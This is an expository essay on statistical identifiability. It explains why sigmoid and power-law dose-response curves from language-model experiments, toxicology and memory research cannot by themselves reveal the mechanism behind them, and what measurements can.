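# Why the shape of a behavioural curve does not identify a model's internal mechanism, and what evidence can

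## Curves, doses and what it means to identify a mechanism

A dose-response curve plots a measured behaviour against the amount of whatever an experimenter varies. That amount is called the dose, and a series of tests in which only the dose changes is called a sweep. Pharmacologists and toxicologists have long drawn such curves for drugs and poisons. Researchers who study language models now draw them too, recording how the output changes as they add noise to a model's internal state, corrupt part of its input or lengthen its task. The curves often have a familiar shape, such as an S, a power law or a sudden jump, and researchers sometimes infer a mechanism from the shape. That inference is justified only if the mechanism is identifiable, meaning that enough data of the same kind would distinguish it from its rivals.

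Suppose a researcher asks a language model a thousand yes-or-no questions and adds varying amounts of random noise to the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. At low noise, almost no answers change. As the noise increases, the share of changed answers rises steeply and then levels off, producing an S-shaped curve. The researcher concludes that the model contains a switch, a component that stays off until the noise reaches a critical level and then turns on.

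In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed eight models' internal processing of one sentence, either by adding Gaussian noise or by zeroing a random fraction of the numbers, and asked the models whether anything had perturbed it. On undisturbed sentences, no model answered "Yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise, most models answered "Yes" in at least 95.9% of trials, and for five of the eight the share of "Yes" answers was roughly S-shaped in the strength of the disturbance. The researchers did not infer from this shape that the models contain an internal switch. They also asked control questions whose right answer was "No", such as whether an English sentence was in French, and "Yes" answers stayed at or below 17.1%. These controls ruled out the explanation that noise simply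 pushes models towards "Yes", which the shape of the main curve could not have done.

An S-shaped curve shows that a model contains a switch only if several other things are true. On a single question, some internal quantity must stay nearly flat, jump within a narrow band of doses and then stay flat again. The jump must be present before the answer is scored, and it must cause the answer to change. Most importantly, models without a switch must produce some other curve. A smooth S also counts against the simplest version of the idea, because if a thousand questions all tripped one switch at the same dose, the curve would jump vertically. A gradual S requires either a soft switch or switches that trip at different doses on different questions.

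A "mechanism" here is the organisation of a model's internal states, and of the operations on them, that together produce a behaviour. This definition follows *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). They also note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. A dose-response curve summarises inputs and outputs, so models with different mechanisms may produce the same curve.

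### From activations to answers

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each by a long vector of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position is an activation. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer reads from a running sum and adds its own output to it:

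h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the running sum after layer ℓ, which researchers call the residual stream. The attention part mostly moves information between token positions, and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

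p(v) = e^(l(v)) / Σ_u e^(l(u))

where l(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over all tokens u. The system then either takes the token with the highest logit, the arg-max, or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

With only two possible answers, the softmax reduces to p(Yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = l(Yes) − l(No). Statisticians also use "logit" for the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which for "Yes" is exactly m in the two-answer case. In a longer list, the log-odds of one option against another still equals the difference of their raw logits, whatever the other options' logits are, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) points out. The margin is the logit of the favoured answer minus that of its strongest rival. An arg-max answer changes when the margin passes through zero.

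Steering vectors and probes are two common tools in this literature for working with activations. A steering vector v is a direction that an experimenter adds to the residual stream with a chosen strength α, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. Researchers often compute v by taking the average activation over texts that show some trait and subtracting the average over texts that do not. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it.

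### Doses and shapes

Almost any quantity that can be varied can serve as a dose, including steering strength, the share of corrupted characters or tokens, the length of a task, and the number of attempts a model gets. The number of worked examples in the prompt can also serve, and Fornasiere and colleagues varied it from zero to nine pairs in a second experiment. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model's output back to it for 30 steps, injected between 5 and 400 tokens of foreign text, and checked whether the loop ended in a different place from a matching undisturbed run. About 40 tokens gave 50% disagreement, which he reports as the half-effect dose, or ED50, a term from pharmacology. The curve flattened near 67%. But two undisturbed runs already disagreed about 35% of the time through random sampling alone, so citing the ED50 without that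 baseline would greatly overstate the effect of the tokens.

A curve's shape depends partly on the choice of dose. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) used random noise on a model's weights partly because such noise is graded and gives smooth curves, whereas setting activations to zero tends to produce sudden collapse. The shape also depends on the unit on the horizontal axis. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how often the top-ranked token changed in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models. She plotted the same flip rates against two standard distances between the original and altered probabilities. Against total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference, the points lay near a straight line. Against the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm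 of the ratio between the two probabilities, the flip rate grew roughly as a square root. This is expected for small disturbances, because margins shift in proportion to the disturbance while the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows with its square.

Three formulas cover most of the shapes that researchers report. The logistic sigmoid is

R(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(d − d₀)))

with d the dose, d₀ the dose at which the response R reaches one half, and k the steepness. On a log-odds scale it is a straight line with slope k. The power law is R(d) = a·d^b, which becomes a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic. The step is R(d) = 0 for d below a threshold θ and R(d) = 1 from θ upwards. As k grows without limit the sigmoid turns into the step, so the two shapes shade into each other.

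### Three places for a bend

One formula keeps the possible sources of a shape apart:

R(d) = (1/N) Σ_i g(z_i(d))

Item i is one of the N prompts, questions or tasks in the test set. The variable z_i(d) is an internal quantity, such as a margin, when the model processes item i at dose d. The rule g converts it into a scored response, such as right or wrong, changed or unchanged, or a probability. Plotting g(z_i(d)) against d gives the item curve, and averaging the item curves over all N items gives the aggregate curve, R(d). A bend in R may come from z, from g, or from the averaging.

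Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by 1, 2 and 3 logits on three items, and each unit of dose reduces that lead by half a logit. Every z_i is a straight line. If g indicates only whether the lead has reached zero, the items flip at doses 2, 4 and 6, and the aggregate curve is a staircase with three equal steps. With thousands of items, and most leads near the middle of the range, the staircase smooths into an S. If g instead gives the probability of the wrong answer, each item's curve is already an S before averaging.

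Such accounts can predict exactly the same curve. Let S(d) be the logistic sigmoid with d₀ = 5 and k = 1, which gives 12% changed answers at dose 3, 50% at dose 5 and 88% at dose 7. Each of the following models produces this curve.

| Internal quantity z | Scoring rule g | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the changed answer rise steadily: z = d − 5 | Softmax probability | All alike |
| Log-odds rise steadily from different starting points: z = d − θ_i | Arg-max: changed once z reaches 0 | Share with θ_i below d equals S(d) |
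| A component saturates gradually: z = S(d) | Chance of a changed answer equals z | All alike |
| A switch jumps from 0 to 1 at θ_i | Changed if the switch is on | Share with θ_i below d equals S(d) |

Only the last row contains a switch in the researcher's sense. The second and fourth rows describe a mixture, which is a population of items with different thresholds. Even the item curves match in those two rows, because each is a step at θ_i.

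Work on real models includes examples of all three kinds. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the best example of a bend in z. The researchers replaced the activation at the end of one prompt with a blend that shifted towards a second prompt's activation in 50 small steps, and measured how far the model's final internal state moved from its starting point. When the prompts differed in what should come next ("...the street was very" against "...the street was in"), the distance stayed flat, jumped and stayed flat again. For near-synonymous prompts, it rose almost in a straight line. These individual curves were measured inside the model, without an arg-max, softmax or average over items, so the jump belongs to the internal response itself. This is the sort of evidence the switch hypothesis needs, although it does not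 show that any one component does the switching.

The choice of score can add a bend to a behavioural curve or remove one. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves this for a simplified model in which logits change linearly with steering strength and then pass through a softmax. The average probability of the target concept's tokens rises as a sigmoid, even though nothing in the model acts as a switch. The probability of most individual tokens of that concept rises and then falls, so a researcher who scores one word would report a different shape from one who scores the whole concept in the same sweep. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar discrepancy after corrupting characters in the input of GPT-2, an early language model. Between 30% and 50% corruption, the difference between clean and corrupted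 outputs rose from 0.88 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, while negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives the tokens of a text lower probability, fell from 7.21 to 6.73.

A scoring rule can also merge behaviours that have little in common. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Huang and Zhang observe that a flip rate under a user's pushback counts correcting an error the same as abandoning a right answer.

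Felicio's analysis shows how an averaged curve depends on the test items. For small, symmetric disturbances, the flip rate is approximately the density of margins at zero times the average size of the margin shift, divided by two because only shifts towards the boundary can flip an answer. The same model under the same disturbance will therefore give different curves on two test sets with different numbers of near-ties. This also affects measurements of sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's wrong suggestion. A model that flips less often may only have started with larger margins, so Yao and colleagues compare suggestions within groups of items that have similar margins. Janiak and colleagues add that a median curve over many prompt pairs could sharpen either because more of the individual curves become sharp or because their jumps, previously scattered, move closer together.

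### What a curve can identify

Systems biologists, who fit equations to cells they can only partly observe, have terms for this problem. Their models also have hidden states and an observation function that maps those states to measurements. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) defines a parameter as structurally identifiable if all settings of the model that produce the same output give that parameter the same value. If its value can differ between such settings, because a change in another parameter cancels the effect, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable, and collecting more of the same data cannot determine it.

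The three-item example has this defect. An item flips when the dose times the push per unit of dose reaches the lead. Doubling every lead and the push leaves each item's flip dose unchanged, so even ten million flip records would determine only the ratio of lead to push, not either quantity. A single reading of the logits at dose zero would give the leads, and the push could then be calculated from the ratio. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) states the general rule that more informative data of the same kind cannot remove a structural gap, and that the experimenter must change what the experiment measures.

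Practical non-identifiability is easier to fix. Perfect data would determine the model's parameters uniquely, but the actual data are too few or too noisy, so the confidence interval of some parameter has no finite end. Wieland and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which more measurements of the same kind would make the interval finite. Suppose a sweep tests only doses 0, 4, 6 and 10, and finds that no answers change at the first two and all answers change at the last two. A step at 5 fits, and so does any sufficiently steep sigmoid that rises between 4 and 6, so k has a lower bound but no upper one. If the true curve is a sigmoid, testing doses between 4 and 6 will reveal its slope. Fornasiere and colleagues took this approach when they re-ran one experiment with finer dose steps for models whose accuracy had shifted too abruptly.

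The definitions concern parameters within one model, but they extend to mechanisms if we treat the choice of mechanism as another parameter. The failure in the table is then structural: more questions and doses would bring the measured curve closer to S(d), but all four rows would still fit it perfectly. The estimate of the steepness k would become very precise, but its meaning would still depend on the assumed mechanism. In the first row, k = 1 means that each unit of dose moves the log-odds by one. In the second, it describes how widely the items' thresholds scatter, not how fast anything moves inside the model. A narrow confidence interval around k therefore shows how well the data determine k under an assumed mechanism, but is no evidence for that mechanism.

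Examining the inside of a model rules out many rival explanations, though perhaps not all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several circuits (sub-networks) reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in more than one way. This ambiguity matters less for coarser questions. Measurements can settle whether the margin on a given item drifts or jumps, even if they leave several candidates for the circuit that moves it.

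## How different processes produce the same sigmoid

A response curve is S-shaped when it starts near a floor, ends near a ceiling and changes most in between. Many processes meet these conditions for unrelated reasons. Some produce exactly the same equation, and others produce curves that differ by less than most experiments can measure.

### A steady push on the log-odds

The simplest case needs no threshold at all. Suppose each unit of dose raises the logit of one answer v by k and leaves every other logit alone. The softmax probability p of that answer then obeys

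log(p/(1 − p)) = l(v) − log Σ_(u≠v) e^(l(u)) = k(d − d₀)

The sum covers only the other tokens, so it doesn't change with the dose, and p is exactly a logistic sigmoid with half-effect dose d₀ and steepness k. With k = 1, one more unit of dose always raises the logit by 1, but it raises p from 50% to 73% in the middle of the curve and only from 98.2% to 99.3% near the top.

### Sharp items and noisy items

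When every item instead has its own sharp threshold, θ_i, the aggregate curve is the cumulative distribution of those thresholds. Normally distributed thresholds give the cumulative normal curve, Φ, which is the curve fitted in a probit model. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, describes how Gaddum and Bliss made this model the standard analysis of poison tests in the 1930s. They treated the dose as fixed and attributed the scatter in responses to differences in individual tolerance.

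The thresholds need not be normally distributed. Any curve that rises from 0 to 1 without falling is the cumulative distribution of some set of thresholds, so an aggregate curve of that kind cannot rule out a population of items that each switch abruptly at their own threshold.

Identical items can produce the same sigmoid if their responses are noisy. Suppose every item has the same threshold μ, and its answer changes whenever the dose d plus a random disturbance exceeds μ. If the disturbance is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s_w, the chance of a changed answer is Φ((d − μ)/s_w). Ecotoxicologists call this account "stochastic death" and the account in which thresholds differ between items "individual tolerance", as *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide* (2024) explains.

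Random sampling of tokens is one source of such noise in a language model. Drawing an answer from the softmax probabilities is mathematically equivalent to adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and choosing the answer with the highest total. With two answers, the difference between these random numbers follows a logistic distribution. The steady push on the log-odds is therefore also a noisy-threshold model, with logistic instead of normal noise.

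Real test sets probably combine both kinds of variation. Let the thresholds be normal with mean μ and standard deviation s_b (b for "between items"), and let each response carry independent normal noise ε with standard deviation s_w (w for "within an item"). An answer changes when d + ε exceeds θ_i, or equivalently when θ_i − ε is less than d. The difference θ_i − ε is itself normal, with mean μ and variance s_b² + s_w², so the aggregate curve is

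R(d) = Φ((d − μ)/√(s_b² + s_w²))

If μ = 5 and the two variances sum to 4 in each of three populations, all three give 16% changed answers at dose 3, 50% at dose 5 and 84% at dose 7. Their percentages are also equal at every other dose.

| s_b | s_w | Single items at dose 5 | Single items at dose 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Half change on every run, half on none | 84% change on every run, 16% on none |
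| 0 | 2 | Every item changes on 50% of runs | Every item changes on 84% of runs |
| 1.6 | 1.2 | An item with θ = 5 changes on 50% of runs, one with θ = 6.6 on 9% | The same two items change on 95% and 63% of runs |

When each item is tested once at each dose, an item from the sharp population switches once, while an item from the noisy population may switch back and forth several times in the middle of the dose range. In the mixed population, each item's curve is S-shaped but about 1.7 times as steep as the aggregate curve, because averaging over items with different thresholds flattens the curve.

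This difference determines whether repeated runs can reduce errors. Suppose a changed answer is an error and the dose is 3, so that 16% of answers are wrong. In the noisy population, running each item five times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to about 3%. In the sharp population it would not help, because the same 16% of items would fail every time. The aggregate curve depends only on the sum s_b² + s_w², so no amount of aggregate data can separate the two terms, and separating them requires running the same item repeatedly.

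### Growth that depends on its own progress

When the dose is elapsed time, an S can come from a process that speeds itself up and then runs out of room. Let y be the share of the eventual total reached so far, and let it grow at the rate

dy/dt = βy(1 − y)

Growth is slow at first because y is small and drives its own growth, and slow at the end because little remains to be gained. Dividing both sides by y(1 − y) shows that the log-odds of y increase at the constant rate β. The solution is again the logistic sigmoid produced by a steady push on a logit, although here y is an accumulating quantity, not the probability of an answer.

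The Belgian mathematician Verhulst published this equation in 1838 as a model of human populations, and chemists later used it for reactions whose product speeds up the reaction. The equation can fit population data closely and still give a wrong forecast. Cramer reports that Pearl and Reed rediscovered the curve in 1920 and fitted it to United States census figures. It matched the data from 1790 to 1910 well but predicted a maximum population of 197 million, and the country had about 270 million people when Cramer wrote. The early data had not determined the maximum, which may not have been fixed anyway.

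### Saturation and the Hill exponent

Biochemists meet sigmoids when several small molecules (ligands) bind to one protein. Binding is cooperative if one bound molecule makes it easier for the next to attach. The usual formula for the bound fraction is the Hill equation,

φ = x^n / (K^n + x^n)

where x is the ligand concentration, K is the concentration at which half the protein is bound and n is the Hill coefficient. With n = 1 the curve rises fastest at the start and bends towards its ceiling, with no S. With n above 1 it becomes an S. Dividing through by x^n gives φ = 1/(1 + (K/x)^n), which is a logistic sigmoid in the logarithm of x, with slope n.

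Hill devised his equation to describe oxygen binding to haemoglobin. The exponent n would equal the number of binding sites if all the ligands attached in a single step, but *Cooperativity in Binding Processes* (2015) notes that this mechanism holds for no real system and treats n as an empirical coefficient. The number of sites is only an upper limit for n, and *Safe uses of Hill's model* (2011) adds that n would reach it only under very strong cooperativity. A fitted value of 2.8 could therefore come from a protein with three or more sites.

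The Hill coefficient can also rise when binding sites do not influence one another. *Number of active transcription factor binding sites is essential* (2006) models a gene regulated by a protein that binds in pairs. With one binding site, the response has a Hill coefficient of exactly 2. With three sites that bind pairs independently, the fitted coefficient is about 2.4, which matches neither the number of sites nor the number of molecules. Similarly, a researcher who fits a Hill curve to a steering sweep and gets n = 3 has measured the curve's steepness, but does not yet have reason to think that three components of the model act together.

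Variation between individuals makes the curve even harder to interpret. Warner and James, in *The Dose-response Relationship of the Ehrlich Ascites Tumour*, considered how the number of tumour cells injected into animals relates to the share that develop tumours. If a tumour needs several viable cells to start, the curve is steeper than if one cell is enough, and its slope gives an estimate of the number required. If the animals differ in susceptibility, the curve is flatter. Because both effects may be present, a moderate slope could mean one cell and uniform animals, or several cells and varied ones.

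### Curves that become sigmoid on a logarithmic axis

Some S-curves owe their shape to the horizontal axis. Suppose an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps, has the same chance of failing in every minute. Its hazard (the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far) is then a constant, λ, and the chance that it has failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

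On an ordinary time axis, this curve is steepest at the start and flattens steadily. If λ is 1% per minute, about 1% of runs have failed after one minute, 10% after ten minutes, 63% after 100 minutes and nearly all after 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, which spaces those four times equally, the curve is S-shaped. It is steepest at t = 1/λ, or 100 minutes, even though the agent's risk of failing is the same in the hundredth minute as in the first. Estimates of an agent's "half-life", the task length at which half of its runs have failed, also assume a constant risk.

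The Hill equation with n = 1 also produces a sigmoid curve when dose is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In *Dose-Incidence Relationships Derived from Superposition of Distributions of Individual Susceptibility*, Lutz, Lutz and Andersen (2006) point out that this shape comes only from the data transformation, which stretches the low-dose end towards minus infinity. They argue that toxicologists often overlook the difference between such a curve, which describes the strength of an effect within an individual, and a dose-incidence curve, which describes the share of individuals that show the effect.

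Their main example combines the two. A cell divides when a hormone occupies enough of its receptors. Occupancy follows the Hill equation with n = 1 and K = 1, so it is one third at concentration 0.5, one half at concentration 1 and two thirds at concentration 2. The occupancy needed for division varies between cells, following a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.17. About 16% of cells therefore divide at concentration 0.5, 50% at 1 and 84% at 2. On a linear concentration axis the curve is asymmetrical, because going from 50% to 84% takes twice as large an increase in concentration as going from 16% to 50%. On a logarithmic axis the two increases have equal length and the curve is symmetrical.

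A cumulative normal curve in log dose can fit the result almost perfectly when the average cell needs half its receptors occupied. Lutz and colleagues obtained this fit from normally distributed differences between cells and a saturating first step, without any multiplication. This weakens the common interpretation that log-normal tolerances mean many independent factors multiply together to set each individual's tolerance. When the average cell needed only 20% occupancy and tolerances varied little, a cumulative normal curve in dose rather than log dose fit slightly better.

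In a second example, they replaced the saturating step with a linear one. Damage to proteins rises in proportion to the dose and each cell dies at its own level of damage, yet the share of dead cells still follows a sigmoid curve as the dose rises. The spread of tolerances influenced the curve's shape more than the mechanism that produced the damage did. They apply the same reasoning to cancer risk, where toxicologists often assume that incidence is linear at low doses because DNA damage is, without accounting for differences in susceptibility between people.

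### Why goodness of fit rarely decides

A few of these processes differ in the exact form of the curve they produce, but the two most common curves, the logistic and the cumulative normal, are nearly identical. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) reports that they are extremely close once the scale of one is multiplied by about 1.7. Cramer calls the resemblance a "sheer algebraic coincidence", because the two formulas have no intrinsic connection.

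The three populations above show how close the curves are. Their common curve, a cumulative normal with μ = 5 and standard deviation 2, can be compared with a logistic sigmoid rescaled to match:

| Dose | Cumulative normal | Rescaled logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 9 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 11 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The curves never differ by as much as one percentage point. At dose 9, a thousand independent trials would give a standard error of about half a point, so a researcher who already knew the midpoint and slope could barely detect the difference. In practice, the researcher estimates both from the same data, and fitting them removes part of the difference. The relative difference is larger at the extremes. At dose 11, the logistic predicts between four and five times as many unchanged answers, but both numbers are so small that measuring them takes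 many trials, and a few mislabelled items could outweigh the difference.

Formal tests do not help much. Chambers and Cox designed one in 1967 that takes each curve in turn as the null hypothesis and tests it against the other. *Choosing between logit and probit models* (2016), a post on econometrics, reports that such tests need relatively large samples and calls the available tools only modestly effective. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) likewise finds that the two curves fit and predict equally well when there are few or moderately many input variables. Goodness of fit can more easily exclude curves with a different symmetry or much heavier tails, but several mechanisms can usually produce the similar shapes that remain.

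Fits to AI agents run into the same difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents about 230 tasks and models success as a logistic function of the logarithm of the time a human would need. The length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% is the agent's "time horizon". METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares this curve with a range of alternatives, including a Weibull survival curve, which treats failure as a death whose hazard may rise or fall over time. The logistic suggests a contest between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty, while the Weibull suggests an accumulation of risk. METR tested them by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic with one slope shared by all models did best, and the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did about equally well.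 (The tasks also differ in topic and messiness, so task length is not a pure dose here.)

For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the comparison, reasonable curves with similar accuracy gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that varied by a factor of 2. METR also altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted logistic shallower, and without them it could drop more steeply. An estimate from the middle of such a curve therefore depends partly on the shape assumed at its ends.

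### Choosing a curve by its mechanism

When several curves fit equally well, a researcher may prefer the one whose mechanism seems most plausible, as statisticians have long done. When Berkson proposed the logistic for poison tests in 1944, leading biometricians thought it inferior to the probit because it was not based on a natural distribution of tolerances. He tried to justify it with the y(1 − y) argument from chemistry, but that argument concerns a process over time, and it did not convince them. Cramer finds it surprising in retrospect that they cared so much. Their objection was also weaker than it seemed, since thresholds can follow a logistic distribution as easily as a normal one. For instance, *Toxicokinetic-toxicodynamic modelling of survival of Gammarus pulex in multiple pulse exposures* (2012) draws its individual thresholds from a logistic distribution in log dose.

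The most developed recent case is ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026). The researchers gave five AI models 134 long tasks, in areas such as software engineering, scientific analysis and formal proof, and let each model work for 12 hours with feedback on its submissions. They recorded the best score so far at each moment and averaged it over all tasks. For every model the average closely followed

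S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling and t_mid the time at which the score reaches half of it. They call this a log-sigmoid. It is algebraically the Hill equation, with time in place of concentration, and it accounted for at least 99.7% of the variance in each model's average curve. They then compared it with four other curves, measuring the error in points on a 100-point scale.

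| Curve | Error | Share of ceiling at which growth in log time peaks | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | 50% | Solved parts help to unlock the rest |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | 50% | Difficulties have a log-normal spread |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | 37% | Growth winds down as the system matures |
| Weibull | 0.404 | 63% | Repeated attempts that do not build on each other |
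| Straight line in log time | 0.717 | None | Progress without a ceiling |

The straight line fits the data clearly worse than the S-curves, whose errors differ from one another by at most 0.014 of a point. The researchers accept that fit cannot decide between the S-curves, and they describe their choice of the log-sigmoid as "a mechanistic preference, not an empirical exclusion".

Their mechanism treats each task as a network of small units of score. Each unit an agent unlocks makes neighbouring units easier to unlock, as when a working program makes later debugging possible. If the network is well mixed, the rate of progress is proportional to the unlocked share times the locked share, or y(1 − y). They use the logarithm of time because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching an agent must do. They reject the Gompertz curve because its relative growth is fastest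 at the start, when an agent is still working out how to make progress. They reject the log-probit because they associate it with independent factors that multiply, whereas an agent's progress depends on what it has already done.

They also tested the repeated-attempts explanation. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without interruption or made six two-hour attempts, with everything erased in between and only the best result kept. The continuous runs reached 43.0 points and the restarts reached 36.1. This is good evidence that retaining earlier work matters, and it does not depend on the shape of any curve.

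It is much weaker evidence for y(1 − y). Suppose each task needs a certain amount of uninterrupted work, with a breakthrough after one hour on some tasks and after eight on others, and solving one part never helps with another. A two-hour attempt could never reach an eight-hour breakthrough, so continuous runs would still do better. If the breakthrough times had a suitable spread, the average would also be a log-sigmoid. This is the same model as the population of sharp items, with time as the dose, and it predicts both main results.

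The individual task curves make this rival explanation hard to dismiss. They include long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs as well as smooth gains, and the log-sigmoid fits better as the researchers average over more tasks. Their derivation allows individual tasks to have jagged curves, but it gives a single log-sigmoid for the average only if the tasks have nearly the same midpoint and speed. If half the tasks are complete and the other half have not started, the average y is 0.5, where the growth law predicts the fastest progress. But y(1 − y) is zero on every task, so the average does not grow. The researchers acknowledge that widely spread midpoints could still produce a smooth S, but its fitted midpoint and slope would then summarise the mix of tasks rather than be constants of the learning process.

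The argument against the log-probit also does not carry over to an average. Completion times across tasks may be close to log-normal even when progress within a task depends heavily on earlier steps. Multiplying factors are only one source of such a spread, as Lutz and colleagues' cells illustrate.

The researchers propose a test based on where growth in log time peaks. A peak near half the ceiling would favour the log-sigmoid or the log-probit, an earlier peak the Gompertz, and a later one the Weibull. The test depends on the ceiling, which is estimated separately for each curve. It also needs good data from early in the run, because all five models had reached 70% to 76% of their 12-hour scores within two hours. Even a clear peak at one half would not rule out the log-probit or the sharp-item account.

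The choice of the log-sigmoid therefore adds no evidence for the mechanism that motivated it. The researchers describe the frontier account as a sufficient explanation of the average curve, and it may be correct. A more direct test would give agents versions of the same task with different shares already solved and measure their progress over the next hour. If solved parts help agents solve the rest, progress should be slow when little is solved, faster near the middle and slow again towards the end, within single tasks as well as in their average.

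## How different processes produce the same power law

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. It falls by the same factor each time the quantity on the horizontal axis grows tenfold. Researchers report power laws for forgetting, practice, repeated attempts at a problem and the evidence a model gains from examples in its prompt. An exponential decay, which a constant hazard produces, falls by the same factor over every equal interval. A power law therefore suggests a process that slows down, but averaging many exponentials with different rates can also produce one, even though each item's rate stays constant.

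### Exponential items with a power-law average

Suppose item i survives to time t with probability e^(−r_i t). "Survives" may mean that a person still remembers a word, or that a model has not yet solved a problem. Each item keeps its own rate r_i, but the rates differ between items and follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. With shape a and rate parameter b, its density is

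f(r) = b^a r^(a−1) e^(−br) / Γ(a)

where the constant b^a/Γ(a) scales the total probability to one. The average survival is then

R(t) = ∫ e^(−rt) f(r) dr = (b^a/Γ(a)) ∫ r^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)r) dr

The last integral has the form of a gamma density without its constant, with b + t in place of b, so it equals Γ(a)/(b+t)^a. The two gamma functions cancel, which leaves

R(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

With a = 0.5 and b = 10, the mean rate is a/b = 0.05. The table compares the population with a single item that has this rate.

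| Time t | Average survival | Survival of an item with rate 0.05 | Mean rate among surviving items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | Practically 0 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | Practically 0 | 0.00005 |

The average follows a power law even though no individual item does. The fast items disappear early, so the remaining items are increasingly slow ones. The mean rate among survivors, a/(b + t), is also the population's hazard. It falls a hundredfold between t = 100 and t = 10,000, while each item's hazard stays constant.

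The curve is straight on logarithmic axes only at late times. Its slope at time t is −at/(b + t), which is −0.25 at t = 10, −0.45 at t = 100 and close to its final value of −0.5 from t = 1,000 onwards.

Identical items that really do slow down can produce the same curve. Give every item a strength x that starts at 1 and shrinks at the rate

dx/dt = −0.05x³

The solution is x = (1 + t/10)^(−0.5), which matches the average above at every t. We therefore can't tell from the average alone whether each item decays at a constant rate or all the items are identical and decay ever more slowly.

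### The dispute over forgetting curves

Psychologists argued about this problem in the 1990s. Power functions fitted the averages from many forgetting experiments well, and some researchers concluded that memory itself follows a power law. The choice of curve matters for theories of memory because exponential decay implies that an old memory is as likely to vanish in the next hour as a new one, whereas a power law implies that memories become more durable with age.

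In 1997, critics used simulations and published data to show that averaging exponential curves can produce a power curve as an artefact, especially when the curves decay at very different rates. In their simulations, the artefact was small when the rates had a normal or rectangular distribution and the scores contained no noise. It could be large with some kinds of noise and with scores confined to a limited range. Researchers therefore needed to check whether averaging had produced the power law they observed.

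The critics also suggested averaging the curves with a geometric mean. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the ordinary average of the logarithms. Since the logarithm of e^(−r_i t) is −r_i t, the geometric mean of many exponential curves is another exponential with the average rate, which would be e^(−0.05t) in the example above. The geometric mean of a set of power laws is also a power law, so this method preserves either shape if all the individual curves share it.

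Defenders of the power law tried this the same year. Their conclusions did not change, and the goodness of fit barely changed. They also fitted each person's data separately and found that a power function described individuals much better than an exponential did. This is convincing evidence that averaging over people did not create the power law in those data.

Geometric averaging does not deal with averaging over items. One person's score is usually the share of items they remember, which is already an arithmetic average. Taking a geometric mean over items would not help, because a single forgotten item scores zero and makes the whole mean zero.

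Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, gave a proof where earlier work had relied on simulation. They derived the gamma result above and pointed out that the averaging step is a Laplace transform, so different distributions of rates produce different average curves. If each item's curve is exponential, only gamma-distributed rates produce exactly this power function, and only identical rates produce an exponential average.

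Other distributions, however, come very close to producing a power law. Murre and Chessa compared a gamma distribution with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 and a half-normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero with its negative half removed). They chose the parameters so that all three averages approach 1/t. At t = 1 the averages are 50%, 63% and 58%. At t = 10 they are 9.1%, 10.0% and 9.8%, and by t = 100 all three round to 1.0%. The distributions look quite different, but they all include rates arbitrarily close to zero, and the slowest items determine the late part of the curve. If every rate exceeded some positive minimum, the average would eventually fall exponentially.

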